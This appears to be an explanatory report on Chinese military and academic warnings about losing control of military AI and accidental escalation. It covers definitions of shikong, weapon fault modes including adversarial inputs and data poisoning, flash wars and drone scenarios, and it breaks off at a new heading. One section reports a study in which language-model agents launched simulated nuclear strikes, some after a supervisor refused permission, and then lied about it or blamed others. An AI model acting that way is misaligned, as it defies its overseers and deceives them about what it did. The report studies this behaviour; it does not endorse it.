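# Chinese expert warnings about loss of control and accidental escalation from military AI

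## What do "loss of control" and "accidental escalation" mean in Chinese writing on military AI?

Chinese military officers, defence engineers, arms-control specialists and international relations scholars have published many warnings that artificial intelligence (AI) in weapons and command systems could behave in ways its users did not foresee, set off clashes that nobody ordered, and make a crisis between nuclear powers harder to stop. Many of them work for the institutions that are building this technology, including the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, and the companies and institutes that supply it.

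The questions that follow all depend on a handful of terms, some of which Chinese authors use loosely. Some concern how an AI-enabled weapon could act against its operators' intentions, how machines on opposing sides could cause a clash, and how a conventional crisis could turn nuclear. Others concern how common the warnings are, who issues them, whether officials share the concern and military doctrine reflects it, and what safeguards the experts want. Another is whether a Chinese author who writes of losing control means the same thing as a Western AI-safety researcher.

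### Intelligentization

Chinese defence writers describe the modernization of the PLA as three overlapping phases. Mechanization (机械化) equips the force with tanks, ships and aircraft. Informatization (信息化) links them together. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) describes it as the use of information technology to improve command, aid precision strikes and operate in space, cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum. Intelligentization (智能化) rebuilds the force around AI. In a 2017 speech, Xi Jinping urged the PLA to speed up intelligentization and called for basic mechanization by 2020, so the third phase was starting while the first was still unfinished.

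No official document explains how the PLA would fight an intelligentized war, and Bresnick thinks the definitions are vague on purpose. Kania (2020) points out in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* that the PLA's official dictionary did define an "AI weapon" as early as 2011, as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. Chinese authors write of "AI weapons" or "intelligentized weapons" more often than of autonomous weapons, the usual Western term for systems that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Kania suggests this preference may reflect an interest in how smart the weapon is, which is a separate question from whether a human can still stop it.

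AI's appeal to the PLA has a lot to do with the United States, which Chinese military writers often call the "powerful adversary" (强敌). China's 2019 defence white paper warned of technological surprise and a widening generation gap. Such a gap is hard to close by building more of what the leader already has, but a new technology offers a way around it. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to "overtake on the curve", as a car might pass another on a bend when it cannot on the straight. Chai and Hsieh (2024), two researchers at a Taiwanese defence institute, also see a "window of opportunity" for China to narrow the gap, but in *The Development and Challenges of China's Military Intelligentization* they judge that it cannot reverse its lag in military AI in the short term.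 Most of the Chinese experts whom Bresnick read also put the United States ahead.

The same articles express both hope and worry about military AI. The authors Bresnick studies repeatedly call AI a "double-edged sword". They fear pre-emptive strikes, arms races and difficulty controlling escalation, yet they appear to favour building the systems anyway, because success would give the PLA its best chance against a stronger opponent. A warning alone is therefore not evidence that its author wants the PLA to hold back.

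### Three senses of *shikong*

Many of these warnings use the word *shikong* (失控), which combines *shi* (to lose) and *kong* (control). Chinese speakers also use it for skidding cars, crowds, prices and tempers. The word alone doesn't indicate who has lost control, or of what.

Li Qiang, a scholar of military law, proposed a definition of "loss of control" in December 2025 for *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)*, from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing. Li writes that Chinese literature has no established definition of the term for AI and that people understand it simply as the opposite of control. He finds two dimensions in the term. A thing may stop working according to its rules or to human wishes, and humans may lose the ability to manage it. He defines loss of control of AI as either the system failing to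 operate in accordance with the objectives humans intended or humans being unable to effectively oversee it and intervene.

The "or" makes the definition broad. A missile that veers towards the wrong ship is out of control even if its crew can still abort the flight. A system that has done everything its makers wanted is also out of control if nobody could stop it from doing something else.

Li also borrows two tests from international law for deciding whether a state controls an armed group. "Overall control" requires that the state finance, train or equip the group and also help to organize or plan its operations. "Effective control" requires proof that the state directly ordered the particular act. Li suggests replacing the armed group with "the AI system" but does not choose between the tests, which could give different answers for the same weapon. A navy that buys an autonomous weapon,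 prepares it and plans its mission seems to have overall control. Effective control is hard to prove if the weapon picks its own targets, because nobody ordered that particular strike.

"Loss of control" has three uses in Chinese writing on military AI. The narrowest refers to a weapon that acts outside what its operators intended or can stop, such as a drone that continues its attack after the operator has recalled it. Tsinghua CISS's list of AI terms, *人工智能术语研究阶段性成果* (2024), repeats the definition of an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon that China gave to the United Nations. Two of the definition's five features concern this kind of loss of control. Nobody can terminate the weapon once it has started, and it learns from its surroundings until its abilities exceed what humans predicted. The list defines controllability (可控性) as humans' ability to guide, supervise, interrupt and shut down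 a system while remaining responsible for what it does.

Loss of control of a crisis means that events move faster or further than political and military leaders can direct, even though every machine may be working as designed. For example, if two fleets use planning software that recommends a counter-move within seconds of each move by the other side, the ships may exchange fire before the two capitals have spoken by telephone. A commentary on China-US Focus, an English-language website, describes this kind of danger when it links rapid AI-enabled decisions and joint strikes to a greater likelihood of "loss of control and escalation" in sensitive regions. According to the Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2021), Chinese scholars call the extreme case a battlefield "singularity", in which combat is so fast that humans must hand it to machines to keep up. This idea is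 hard to reconcile with war situation control, the PLA doctrine that commanders can deliberately manage a conflict's scale, pace and outcome.

In its broadest sense, "loss of control" means that advanced AI escapes human oversight, whether or not a weapon is involved. Li's example, taken from China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, is a system that makes a sudden leap in intelligence, acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humans for control.

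Authors often switch between these uses without saying so. In a statement on American military AI on 11 March 2026, which Tencent News carried as *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*, Defence Ministry spokesman Jiang Bin went from algorithms that hold power over life and death, a point about weapons and who directs them, to technology out of control. The English version of the title has "technological runaway". Among the worries about controllability that Bresnick collected, one author wants restrictions on military AI, and another fears that humans may be unable to control AI fully, which would endanger society. An English commentary from Tsinghua CISS discusses military crises set off by AI and also warns of "loss of control over technological development", apparently meaning that competition between states moves faster than any common rules. Even Li's entry lists under one heading both an AI agent that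 strays from its intended behaviour and terrorists who extract weapons knowledge from a chatbot. In the second case, the chatbot may be doing just what its user asks, and the loss of control is over who has the knowledge.

The Chinese word *shikong* covers two ideas that American experts now define separately. Since 2019, Tsinghua CISS and the Brookings Institution in Washington have run a Track II dialogue (unofficial talks between Chinese and American experts), and each side keeps its own glossary. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) records that the two sides proposed twenty terms for AI risks and exchanged definitions of nine at a meeting in Munich in February 2025. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) now has one entry for "loss of control", which covers AI that humans cannot direct or oversee, including AI that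 deceives or replicates itself, and another for an "out of control AI-powered military crisis". A translator has to decide which of the two a Chinese author meant by *shikong*, though sometimes the author had not chosen between them.

For PLA writers the word may also have a political meaning. Chinese leaders have long prized centralized control of the military, and Kania suggests that they may be unwilling to hand it to individual officers, let alone to machines, for fear of losing the Party's "absolute command". On that reading, a weapon that decides for itself is a problem of loyalty as well as engineering. Kania infers this from history, though, and she stresses that there was no official guidance on human control of such weapons when she wrote.

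### Accidental and inadvertent escalation

Suppose an uncrewed Chinese patrol boat comes within fifty metres of an American destroyer at night, the destroyer sinks it, and China sends warships in response.

Accidental escalation means that a conflict starts or grows because of an event nobody ordered, such as a malfunction or a false alarm. In one version of the story, for example, the boat's navigation software misread its sensors and the boat left the patrol line. No Chinese officer sent it towards the destroyer or knew it was there.

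In another version, the boat did as instructed. A Chinese commander deliberately sent it in close because he thought an uncrewed boat was a mild way to show displeasure. He did not know that the American captain had orders to treat any uncrewed craft within a hundred metres as if it carried a bomb. This is inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows because one side deliberately does something without knowing that it crosses the other side's threshold.

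The accident and the misjudgement call for different remedies. Better testing or a reliable off switch might have prevented the accident, but not the commander's misjudgement. To prevent that, the two navies would have needed to tell each other where their lines were. Only the accident begins with loss of control (*shikong*) of a weapon, but either can end with loss of control of the crisis.

The two cases would look the same to the destroyer's crew. Brookings includes this difficulty in its definition of an out-of-control crisis. In one form of such a crisis, governments have little confidence that they can tell which of their own actions will escalate matters, or whether the other side escalated intentionally. *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (Sisson), a joint piece by members of both Track II delegations, similarly describes a crisis as beginning either with a technical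 failure or with a government using AI provocatively, whether knowingly or not.

The vocabulary does not always separate the two. Brookings groups both under "unintentional escalation". Tsinghua CISS's *中欧人工智能与国际安全二轨对话阶段性报告* (2026), a report on talks with European experts, uses *wuyi shengji* (无意升级), literally "escalation without intent", which could mean either. Others write of *yiwai zhanzheng* (意外战争), accidental or unexpected war. Wu Qiong 武琼 (2025) uses this term in *俄罗斯人工智能军事化的新进展、动因及安全影响*, a study of Russian military AI, to describe a growing danger between Russia and NATO. It means a war that nobody planned, and does not specify whether a malfunction or a misjudgment started it.

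### The nuclear terms

Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear powers have little incentive to strike first or to race for arms. It rests largely on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. If each side knows that the other could still destroy its cities after being attacked, neither gains by attacking. If one side doubts that its own missiles would survive an attack, it has a reason to build more in peacetime and, in a crisis, to fire them before it loses them.

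Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems warn of an attack and carry orders to the nuclear forces. They include radars, satellites, command posts and the links between them. Missiles that survive an attack are of little use without an order to launch. An error in NC3 can do harm even if no weapon malfunctions, because leaders may act on a false warning.

Chinese scholars commonly divide strategic stability as their Western colleagues do. Ding Yi 丁伊 and Jiang Tianjiao 江天骄 (2025), in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*, an article on American military AI, separate crisis stability (whether anyone is tempted to strike first) from arms-race stability (whether anyone is tempted to build more), and think that American AI damages both. By contrast, Jia Zifang 贾子方 and Wang Dong 王栋 (2020), in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义*, argued that AI strengthens the conventional deterrence of the great powers and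 leaves the stability that rests on nuclear deterrence unaffected. They were judging the AI of the time, which they regarded as a tool for processing data by explicit rules. Chinese scholars therefore disagree about AI's effect on nuclear stability, partly because they differ on what AI is. Brookings uses a broader definition of stability, under which neither side has a rational incentive to start using military force of any kind, so even a purely conventional clash would count as a failure of stability.

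### Where the experts publish

Most of the Chinese-language debate takes place in journals that few outsiders read. Over three quarters of the articles that Bresnick examined most closely appeared in publications under the PLA and its academies, the defence industry or other government bodies. PLA university journals such as *National Defense Technology* (国防科技) publish engineering work alongside arguments about how AI will change war. Defence-industry journals are more technical, and an author there may raise loss of control as a flaw for engineers to fix. Some technical writing does not dwell on danger. In *强军利器的人工智能技术*, a survey in an automation journal, Sun Bolin 孙柏林 (2026), from the expert advisory committee of the Chinese Association of Automation, presents AI chiefly as a means of strengthening the military.

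Chinese writing on strategic stability and crisis management is fullest in civilian international relations journals. Jia and Wang, Ding and Jiang, and Wu all published in journals of international or area studies. But civilian and military researchers also publish in each other's journals. Bresnick cites PLA-affiliated authors in *Foreign Affairs Review* (外交评论) and Tsinghua researchers in *National Defense Technology*, so a journal's name doesn't reliably show who employs an author. There is enough Chinese writing on AI in nuclear command and decision-making that the European Leadership Network (2023), a London-based security think tank, compiled an annotated bibliography of it.

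*PLA Daily* (解放军报), the armed forces' newspaper, prints shorter pieces for officers and soldiers, such as a 2019 article on how to combine mechanization, informatization and intelligentization in weapons. Chinese experts also write in English for foreign readers on sites like China-US Focus and through Tsinghua CISS. The intended reader matters when weighing a warning. Bresnick thinks authors writing in Chinese for other defence experts are unlikely to misdescribe the technology deliberately, although censorship and caution shape what they publish. Someone writing in English about the dangers of American AI may be just as sincere, but is also trying to persuade foreign readers.

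## How could an AI-enabled weapon act against its operators' intentions?

An uncrewed patrol boat that leaves its patrol line because its software misread its sensors is a simple case of a weapon out of control. Chinese authors describe several other ways operators could lose control. Bresnick's report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which is based on 59 Chinese journal articles, lists twenty of their concerns in a table. Eight are about explainability, meaning whether anyone can tell why a system gave a particular answer. The rest are about predictability (four), reliability (three), controllability (two), robustness and security (two) and bias (one).

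His notes to the table cite eighteen articles. The call for restrictions and the doubts about full human control come from only two of them, Du Jin's 2022 article on crimes involving AI weapons and Zhang Guyue's 2021 article on AI weapons and the law of war. Neither table entry describes how control could be lost.

Niu Yifeng and Wang Chang, in an article on arms control for autonomous weapons in *National Defense Technology*, attribute the weapons' unpredictability to their use of fuzzy logic, neural networks and deep learning. Leng Xinyu blames the "black box" of machine learning. Wu Xiaolong, Shi Shaozhu and Xia Liangbin, in the *Aerodynamic Missile Journal*, expect unpredictable AI to cause more accidents and mistakes.

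Niu and Wang also fault autonomous weapons in particular for being unreliable, while three other articles find AI in general too unreliable for easy military use. In this part of the table, only Sun Haiyong connects unreliable weapons to war, arguing that they could make conflict between great powers more likely. Sun's article is about American military AI, and the article Bresnick cites for more entries than any other, by Zeng Zilin, studies how the American armed forces are adopting the technology. Some of these worries therefore come from watching the United States, and Bresnick notes that they largely match the Pentagon's own.

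### Faults inside the model

Older weapons software follows rules that an engineer can read. One rule might mark a radar contact as hostile if it approaches above a certain speed without sending a friendly signal. A neural network instead learns from labelled examples, adjusting a very large number of internal values until its answers match the labels. Those values mean little to a person who reads them.

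If engineers train a network on pictures of warships and fishing boats, and most of the warship pictures happen to show rough seas, the network may learn to recognize rough seas instead of warships. It would then pass any test that uses similar pictures, but label a trawler in a storm as a warship. If the engineers could see what the network's answer depended on, they would catch the mistake before deploying the weapon.

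Opacity hides a weapon's other faults but doesn't make the weapon do anything by itself. It may even keep a weapon out of use. Wang Canghong and Hu Caishuang worry that commanders will not trust recommendations nobody can explain.

The most likely hidden fault in an AI-enabled weapon is training data that doesn't resemble real combat. China has not fought a war in over four decades, and Li Boxia and colleagues point out in a defence-electronics journal that the PLA lacks combat data to train intelligent weapons. Exercises are smaller and less intense than battle, and simulations take time and money. Even data from a real war would be hard to label, because in the confusion of combat, with an enemy trying to deceive, nobody may know for certain what a sensor recorded. A paper from the Dalian Naval Academy also reports that the military keeps some of its data on paper and seldom digitizes it.

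An AI-enabled weapon can act against its operators' intentions when it meets something its training did not include. For example, nearly every vessel in an exercise area is taking part, but a busy strait also has ferries, trawlers and coastguard cutters. Some Chinese authors say that sensors struggle to tell military from civilian ships in crowded waters. An ordinary classifier picks the closest label it has unless its designers have given it a way to abstain. Cai Cuihong and Dai Liting add that AI cannot make value judgements or tell combatants from non-combatants. Chen Xi, Ge Tengfei and Song Daoqing, who study AI in intelligence work, expect biased algorithms to produce misjudgements and false alarms.

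More data might not cure this. Zhang Guyue doubts that any amount of it can give an AI weapon combat experience.

### Faults an enemy can plant

Zeng warns that deep neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial samples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. An enemy might paint a pattern on a ship's hull that means nothing to a human but makes the software mislabel the ship. The experts Bresnick cites fear that cruder tricks, such as camouflage and electro-optical decoys, could also fool China's own sensors.

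In data poisoning, an attacker slips false or altered examples into the training data, so the finished model makes errors that its owners do not expect. The experts Bresnick cites note that the more data a military holds, the harder that data is to protect.

An intruder who breaks into a military network could hijack an AI-enabled weapon even if the model makes no error. PLA-affiliated writers in *Foreign Affairs Review* cite a 2011 cyberattack on American Predator and Reaper drones at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, and conclude that even the most advanced militaries are open to intrusion. They worry that intruders could tamper with algorithms as well as paralyse networks and destroy data. If an intruder uses a hijacked weapon to attack another country, that country will probably blame the weapon's owner, who may not know what happened either. According to Bresnick, Chinese experts think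 the risk is greater because a military cannot know whether an adversary is already inside its networks.

### Faults in setting up, trusting and testing

Some authors Bresnick cites worry that configuration errors will cause security risks as AI systems grow more complex. The article he cites for this, by Zhang Xiaojun, is about automated defence of computer networks rather than weapons, but the concern also applies to weapons. If a technician loads last week's patrol area into a drone, for example, the drone may work correctly and still fly to the wrong place. Complexity also means that parts which work alone can fail together, so several authors want developers to test each component by itself and then inside the larger system, such as a drone alone and then in its swarm.

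Operators can make the mistake of relying too much on AI. Zhang Huang and Du Yanyun warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when other evidence points against it, and they think it could lead to inadvertent escalation. For example, an officer might have forty seconds to respond to a contact that the software labels as an incoming missile. The officer can't see why the software applied that label, but it was right in every drill, so the officer approves the shot. If the label is wrong, the officer has ordered a mistaken shot because of the software's error, so human approval is a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

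The same literature contains the opposite fear, that operators will trust AI too little. The same officer might ignore the software during a quiet month and depend on it too heavily in an emergency. Many PLA officers may soon have such software. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul examined thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024 and found demand for AI decision-support systems, among many other things.

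Testing may miss these faults. Chinese experts say that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet, and that tests are expensive and may themselves be dangerous. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) contrast AI with the missiles covered by a Cold War treaty. Inspectors could tell a banned missile from a permitted one that looked identical by measuring the neutrons it gave off. Fujimoto and Benz argue that no comparable measurement of an AI model would reveal harmful behaviour in advance.

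Competition could make matters worse if a government that feared falling behind put a weapon into service before testing was finished. Bresnick does not attribute this link between competition and rushed testing to his authors. He reports that they fear arms races and, separately, that they find China's testing inadequate. At least one, Ma Zhixuan, explicitly calls for caution in applying military AI.

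### When does a fault lead to force?

Most faults make a weapon less effective. A missile that fails to recognize an enemy destroyer, for example, is wasted. A fault leads to an unintended use of force only if it causes the weapon to attack something its operators did not want attacked, and nobody stops it in time. For the conflict to escalate as a result, the other side must also notice the attack and take it seriously enough to respond.

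| Fault | The weapon only fails if | It could use unwanted force if |
|---|---|---|
| Training data unlike combat | it misses a real target | it labels a neutral or friendly vessel as hostile |
| Adversarial input | the enemy hides from it | the enemy makes a bystander look like a target |
| Poisoned data | its errors make it unusable | the false examples teach it to attack the wrong thing |
| Hijacking | the intruder disables it | the intruder turns it on someone else |
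| Configuration error | the mission aborts | it enters the wrong area or follows the wrong rules for opening fire |
| Over-reliance | the crew overlooks a threat the machine missed | the crew acts on a false alarm |

Opacity and poor testing are missing from the table because they cause neither result directly. They let the other faults through.

The cases in the right-hand column differ in likelihood. Adversarial inputs look like the weakest route to escalation, since an enemy who can fool a weapon will normally do so to avoid being hit. Hijacking is more dangerous but requires an intruder who wants a clash or is careless about causing one. Unfamiliar data and over-reliance can cause escalation without any enemy action. They are also most likely to do harm in a crisis, when the surroundings least resemble the training data and the crew has the least time to check.

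Whether anyone can stop the weapon depends partly on its communications. Chinese experts worry a great deal about jammed drone links and the difficulty of communicating underwater, and some recommend more autonomy as the remedy. But a weapon that can keep operating when its operators cannot contact it could also keep operating when it is faulty and they want to recall it.

All of this is reasoning from how the technology works. Bresnick reports no accident with a Chinese AI weapon.

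### The PLA laboratory and the chatbots

One news story seemed to show a Chinese military system already operating in a way that might alarm these authors. On 12 January 2024, the South China Morning Post's *China's military lab AI connects to commercial large language models* described a PLA laboratory whose AI sent battlefield information to Baidu's Ernie and iFlytek's Spark, two commercial large language models, the technology behind chatbots like ChatGPT. The military AI then supposedly wrote its own follow-up questions without human involvement.

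The story rested on a December 2023 paper by Sun Yifeng and colleagues at the PLA's Information Engineering University. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* translates the key passages, which describe much more limited work. Sun's team had proposed, but not built, software that would predict how a battle might develop and leave the final decision to humans. Their experiments consisted of two prompts to Ernie about an American air attack on Libya, and one to Spark with a map of Iraqi and American forces. The newspaper reported that the models successfully predicted the next American move, but Sun's team had already told Ernie in the first prompt what the Americans wanted to hit and that they would attack in two phases.

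The claim about human involvement seems to come from the word 全自动 (fully automatic), which the paper uses to define its method. Pekingnology argues for one side, but it prints the Chinese beside the English, so readers can check the translation. Baidu said that it had no partnership with the university, and that if the researchers had used its model, it would have been the public version. Mobile World Live's *Baidu denies military AI connection* likewise describes researchers using functions open to anyone. Verdict reports that Baidu also said the newspaper later corrected its story to clarify that there was no direct connection. The evidence does not support the claim that a PLA system was querying chatbots on its own.

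The article also quotes a computer scientist in Beijing, who asked not to be named. He thought military use of AI was inevitable but said that current language models could be dangerous if they had unrestricted access to military networks and confidential equipment information. Without care, he said, the *Terminator* scenario might come true. Because the warning is conditional, the correction does not affect it. But it is a single anonymous remark, and the scientist does not explain how such access would lead to disaster.

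Sun's paper is more relevant to over-reliance. According to the South China Morning Post, his team wrote that humans hold on to fixed beliefs, which can make them overestimate or underestimate threats, and that a machine could help correct this. The team was looking for a machine that people would sometimes be right to defer to, whereas Zhang Huang and Du Yanyun worry about officers deferring to machines.

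Other researchers with PLA ties did adapt a language model to gather and process intelligence. Six researchers from three institutions, two of them under the PLA's Academy of Military Science, developed the tool, ChatBIT, from an early version of Meta's freely available Llama, according to a Reuters report in the Taipei Times (2024). A tool like this doesn't fire weapons, so its errors would affect their use only if someone believed them and acted on them.

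### The Tsinghua experiment

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) asked in *Nuclear Deployed* what would happen if a language model could give the order itself. All four are AI researchers with ties to Tsinghua University, not strategists, and they state that the work had no military application or partner. They published it in English in the proceedings of a computational linguistics conference in Vienna.

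They tested twelve language models in 14,400 simulated runs. In each run the model worked as an agent, meaning it chose an action, received the result and chose again. It had a goal and a short list of possible actions, including a catastrophic one such as a nuclear strike. Two of the four scenarios were about war, and two were about laboratories handling chemical or biological dangers. In each pair, the agent pursued a gain in one scenario and tried to prevent a loss in the other.

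A second language model simulated the outside world and, after each round, reported what had happened. The researchers designed these reports to increase the pressure on the agent. The agent had full authority to act. Its instructions encouraged it to ask permission before doing anything catastrophic, and the answer was always no. A run ended when the agent took the catastrophic action or when the rounds ran out.

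Most of the models took the catastrophic action in some runs without being told to, at rates from 13 to 99 per cent. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently refused in the war scenarios. The models made 71.8 per cent of their catastrophic decisions within the first ten rounds. In the war scenarios, agents were more likely to strike when trying to prevent a loss, and they often gave this as their justification. Among ordinary models, those with stronger reasoning had lower rates, but models that reason at length before answering, like OpenAI's o1, had unusually high rates.

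In a second stage, when an agent had acted without asking, the researchers questioned it about what had happened. Many gave false or evasive answers, most often blaming someone else. When the researchers added the sentence "You should never forget your task", the rate of deception rose by a factor of 1.41 to 4.60.

The agents that struck at rates of up to 99 per cent had full authority to act without asking, so their strikes were not disobedience. Xu and colleagues found clearer disobedience when they withdrew that authority. Agents could still take the catastrophic action without requesting permission, or even after a supervisor had explicitly refused it, and models with stronger reasoning were more likely to disobey. Xu and colleagues conclude that restrictions written in ordinary language are not enough, and that the agent's "deploy" button should not be connected to any real system.

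A simulation like this can show that a behaviour is possible, but not how often it would occur in a command post, where the options would not be limited to a short list and no one would be writing events to make matters worse. The models tested are also several generations old.

Other experiments suggest that results depend heavily on the set-up. An earlier American study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), found that agents sometimes escalated even in scenarios with no initial conflict, and occasionally chose nuclear action. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) tested eight leading models on expert-written scenarios and found that they almost never used nuclear weapons but threatened to use them far more often. Yet *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes an experiment by a researcher named Payne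 in which three recent models played simulated nuclear crises, more than 300 turns in all, and every model readily crossed nuclear thresholds.

In the benchmark, a model's answers also often changed when the researchers repeated the same test, and the most escalatory models were among the least consistent. A commander who tried such a model once and found it restrained would know little about what it would recommend the next time.

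## How could autonomous systems on opposing sides cause a clash?

Even if two opposing autonomous weapons have passed every test and nobody has tampered with them, their combined responses can start a fight that neither side wanted.

Suppose two rival navies each send an uncrewed patrol boat into the same strait, programmed to answer any hostile move with one 20 per cent more forceful. Together, the two boats can escalate an accident, though each one's rule looks sensible on its own, firm enough to deter but far from reckless. If a wave pushes one boat closer than usual, the other responds with 1.2 times the force, the first with 1.44 times, and the tenth response is about six times as forceful as the original nudge. By then the boats may have gone from blocking each other to shooting, even though nobody ordered a fight and neither boat malfunctioned.

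The outcome depends on both boats' rules. If one boat answered with 20 per cent more force and the other with 20 per cent less, each full exchange would multiply the force by 0.96 (1.2 × 0.8), and the confrontation would fade. So a navy cannot predict whether an encounter will escalate without knowing the other navy's rule, which is secret.

At two seconds a move, the boats make ten moves in twenty seconds. Human captains can get into the same spiral, but ten moves at ten minutes each take them more than an hour and a half, long enough for someone to telephone headquarters or decide to ignore a provocation.

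PLA authors expect something like this, at least in general terms. *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* (Bresnick 2024), an article on the legal and security site Lawfare, quotes several of them. Experts at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology write that large-scale military use of AI will increase the "uncertainty and uncontrollability of crisis outbreaks and escalations". Scholars affiliated with the PLA Air Force write that AI systems will "aggravate the uncontrollable degree" of crises. Others think autonomous systems could push the two sides towards "infinite escalation". The two boats in the strait would eventually run out of ammunition, but their rules include no earlier stopping point.

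The fragments that Bresnick quotes give conclusions but not the reasoning behind them. He also cautions that such articles are not authoritative PLA guidance. Two texts that Chinese authors published in English are more useful for understanding the reasoning: a 2019 paper from an arms-control association and a 2021 article by Qi Haotian, an international relations scholar at Peking University.

Qi's article is also unusual in discussing the American and Chinese militaries together. Ding and Jiang trace the danger to Washington's pursuit of absolute military superiority, and Wu traces it to Russia's programme. An account of how two systems interact has to cover both sides, which implies that China's own weapons are part of the problem.

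### Speed and the "flash war"

A flash war is a clash that automated systems start and escalate faster than people can step in. The name recalls the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading programs fed a plunge in American share prices, which largely recovered within about half an hour. The comparison is imperfect because a stock exchange can suspend trading and cancel bad trades afterwards.

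The term "flash war" appears in the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Military Implications* (2019), a discussion paper for the Stanley Center, an American policy organization. The Association expects flash wars to come with hypersonic weapons and "cluster operations", in which many intelligent weapons attack from several directions at once. It writes that autonomous fighting between intelligent systems "might be the only way out" in such a war.

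A missile travelling at ten times the speed of sound covers about three kilometres a second, so a ship that detects it 300 kilometres away has about 100 seconds to respond. If thirty such missiles arrive together, an officer has about three seconds for each, which is too little time to look at a track, let alone question it.

The Association mentions flash wars in a survey of what AI can do for armed forces, close to a claim that a simulated fighter flown by software reacted 250 times faster than a human brain. Its later section on worrying issues covers arms races, ethics and law but does not return to flash wars, so the passage should not be read as an alarm. The phrase may also come from abroad, since the Association's endnote cites an article called "Flash Wars" by Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations, alongside a piece from a Chinese defence newspaper. The legal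 questions the paper leaves open include whether a commander should have to activate a machine because it responds faster than a human, and how anyone can tell that an attack is imminent.

The Association also thought that existing weapons that could find and strike targets by themselves, such as the American Aegis and Israel's Iron Dome, had little intelligence, and that crews usually treated autonomous engagement as a last resort. It made an exception for cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum, where it thought humans had to rely on intelligent systems to fight each other.

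That would make a computer network a likely place for the first flash war. Qi (2021) explains in *‘Smart’ warfare and China–U.S. stability* that measures to protect a network can look like preparations for an attack, or like the attack itself. For example, a defensive program might detect an intruder and automatically disable the server the intruder came from. If that server also carried the other side's radar pictures, disabling it would leave that side partly blind during a crisis. Its commanders may conclude that an assault is about to follow and use their weapons before they lose them.

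Qi also worries that faster surveillance and planning leave leaders less time for diplomatic mediation. Keeping a human in the loop, so that a person must approve each action, helps only partly in Qi's view, because the machine still determines what that person sees. Some military thinkers would prefer a human on the loop, who watches the system and can intervene but doesn't have to approve anything in advance. They argue that waiting for approval would make a defence against hypersonic missiles useless. Qi answers that a false alarm from even a purely defensive automated system, which might seem harmless to stability, could start a self-reinforcing escalation.

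A military that distrusts automation may adopt it anyway if its opponent does. According to CNAS's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), reacting faster gives a military a clear competitive advantage but may leave it without effective control over what happens in the war. Such competition is how militaries would reach the battlefield "singularity" that some Chinese military academics expect.

Jia and Wang, by contrast, write that AI helps a force win by speeding up the "Boyd cycle", the loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that pilots and commanders go through. This is part of their case that AI strengthens conventional deterrence. They could be right about that without Qi being wrong, because deterrence works by influencing a government that is considering an attack, so it does not prevent a clash that no government considered.

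### The drone scenario

CNAS's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019) describes what senior officials, military researchers and company executives told Gregory Allen, an American analyst, on four trips to China in the second half of 2018. One official feared that AI would "lower the threshold of military action", since a government may find it easier to order an attack when none of its own people can die. Officials also worried that misperception and unintentional escalation would become more likely because no well-defined norms governed the use of military AI.

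Allen's report is no more specific than that, but he gave a concrete example in an interview with the technology site The Verge, reported in *China is worried an AI arms race could lead to accidental war* (Vincent, 2019). An anonymous Chinese official had told him how a single drone could cause unintentional escalation.

One country sends an autonomous drone towards another and doesn't regard this as a serious step, because there is no pilot to lose. The second country shoots the drone down, and for the same reason doesn't regard that as serious either. As Allen put it, "there's no agreed framework on what message is being sent" by either side's behaviour.

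The scenario ends there, but it is easy to imagine the next step. Each country judges its own action by its intent but the other's by its effects. The first country thought it was making a mild point, so when its neighbour destroys a military aircraft, it sends fighters. The neighbour, which thought it was only driving off an intruder, now sees them approaching.

The scenario is thinly sourced. It comes from one unnamed official, through an American analyst, to a journalist, and Allen doesn't identify the official's ministry or institute. It shows that somebody in the Chinese system had thought about the problem by 2018, but not that the government had.

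Allen added a harder case, in which a drone or robot fires a warning shot at enemy troops. A warning shot is useful because someone chose to fire it, so the troops can infer that the next shot may hit them. If a program fired because the troops crossed a line on a digital map, they can't infer from the shot what the commander intends, or whether the commander knows they are there. The troops may mistake an automatic shot for a human threat and shoot back, or assume that a commander's warning was automatic and keep walking.

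Qi thinks AI systems may also misread people, failing to distinguish a bluff from the start of an overwhelming attack. Treating a bluff as an attack escalates a crisis nobody meant to escalate, while treating an attack as a bluff weakens deterrence because the attacker doesn't meet the resistance it expected.

Qi lists three incidents that an autonomous system could cause by itself: crossing into another country's territory, manoeuvring too close to another country's military vessel, and firing without human authorization. All three are also things that governments do on purpose. The other capital therefore has to work out whether anybody gave an order, and several things make that difficult:

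- Nature can interfere. The framework for an AI-powered crisis in Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* includes signals that the natural world distorts by accident, which could leave a drone acting on false information without any human having touched it.
- Somebody else may be responsible. Qi notes that a third party could tamper with an algorithm and so cause serious misunderstanding between major powers.
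- Governments can lie. A state that did order its boat to approach has every reason to blame the software, so a state whose software really did fail may not find anyone to believe it.

Wu also believes that Russia's use of military AI is making it steadily harder to determine who is responsible for starting or joining a war.

### Predicting the other side's software

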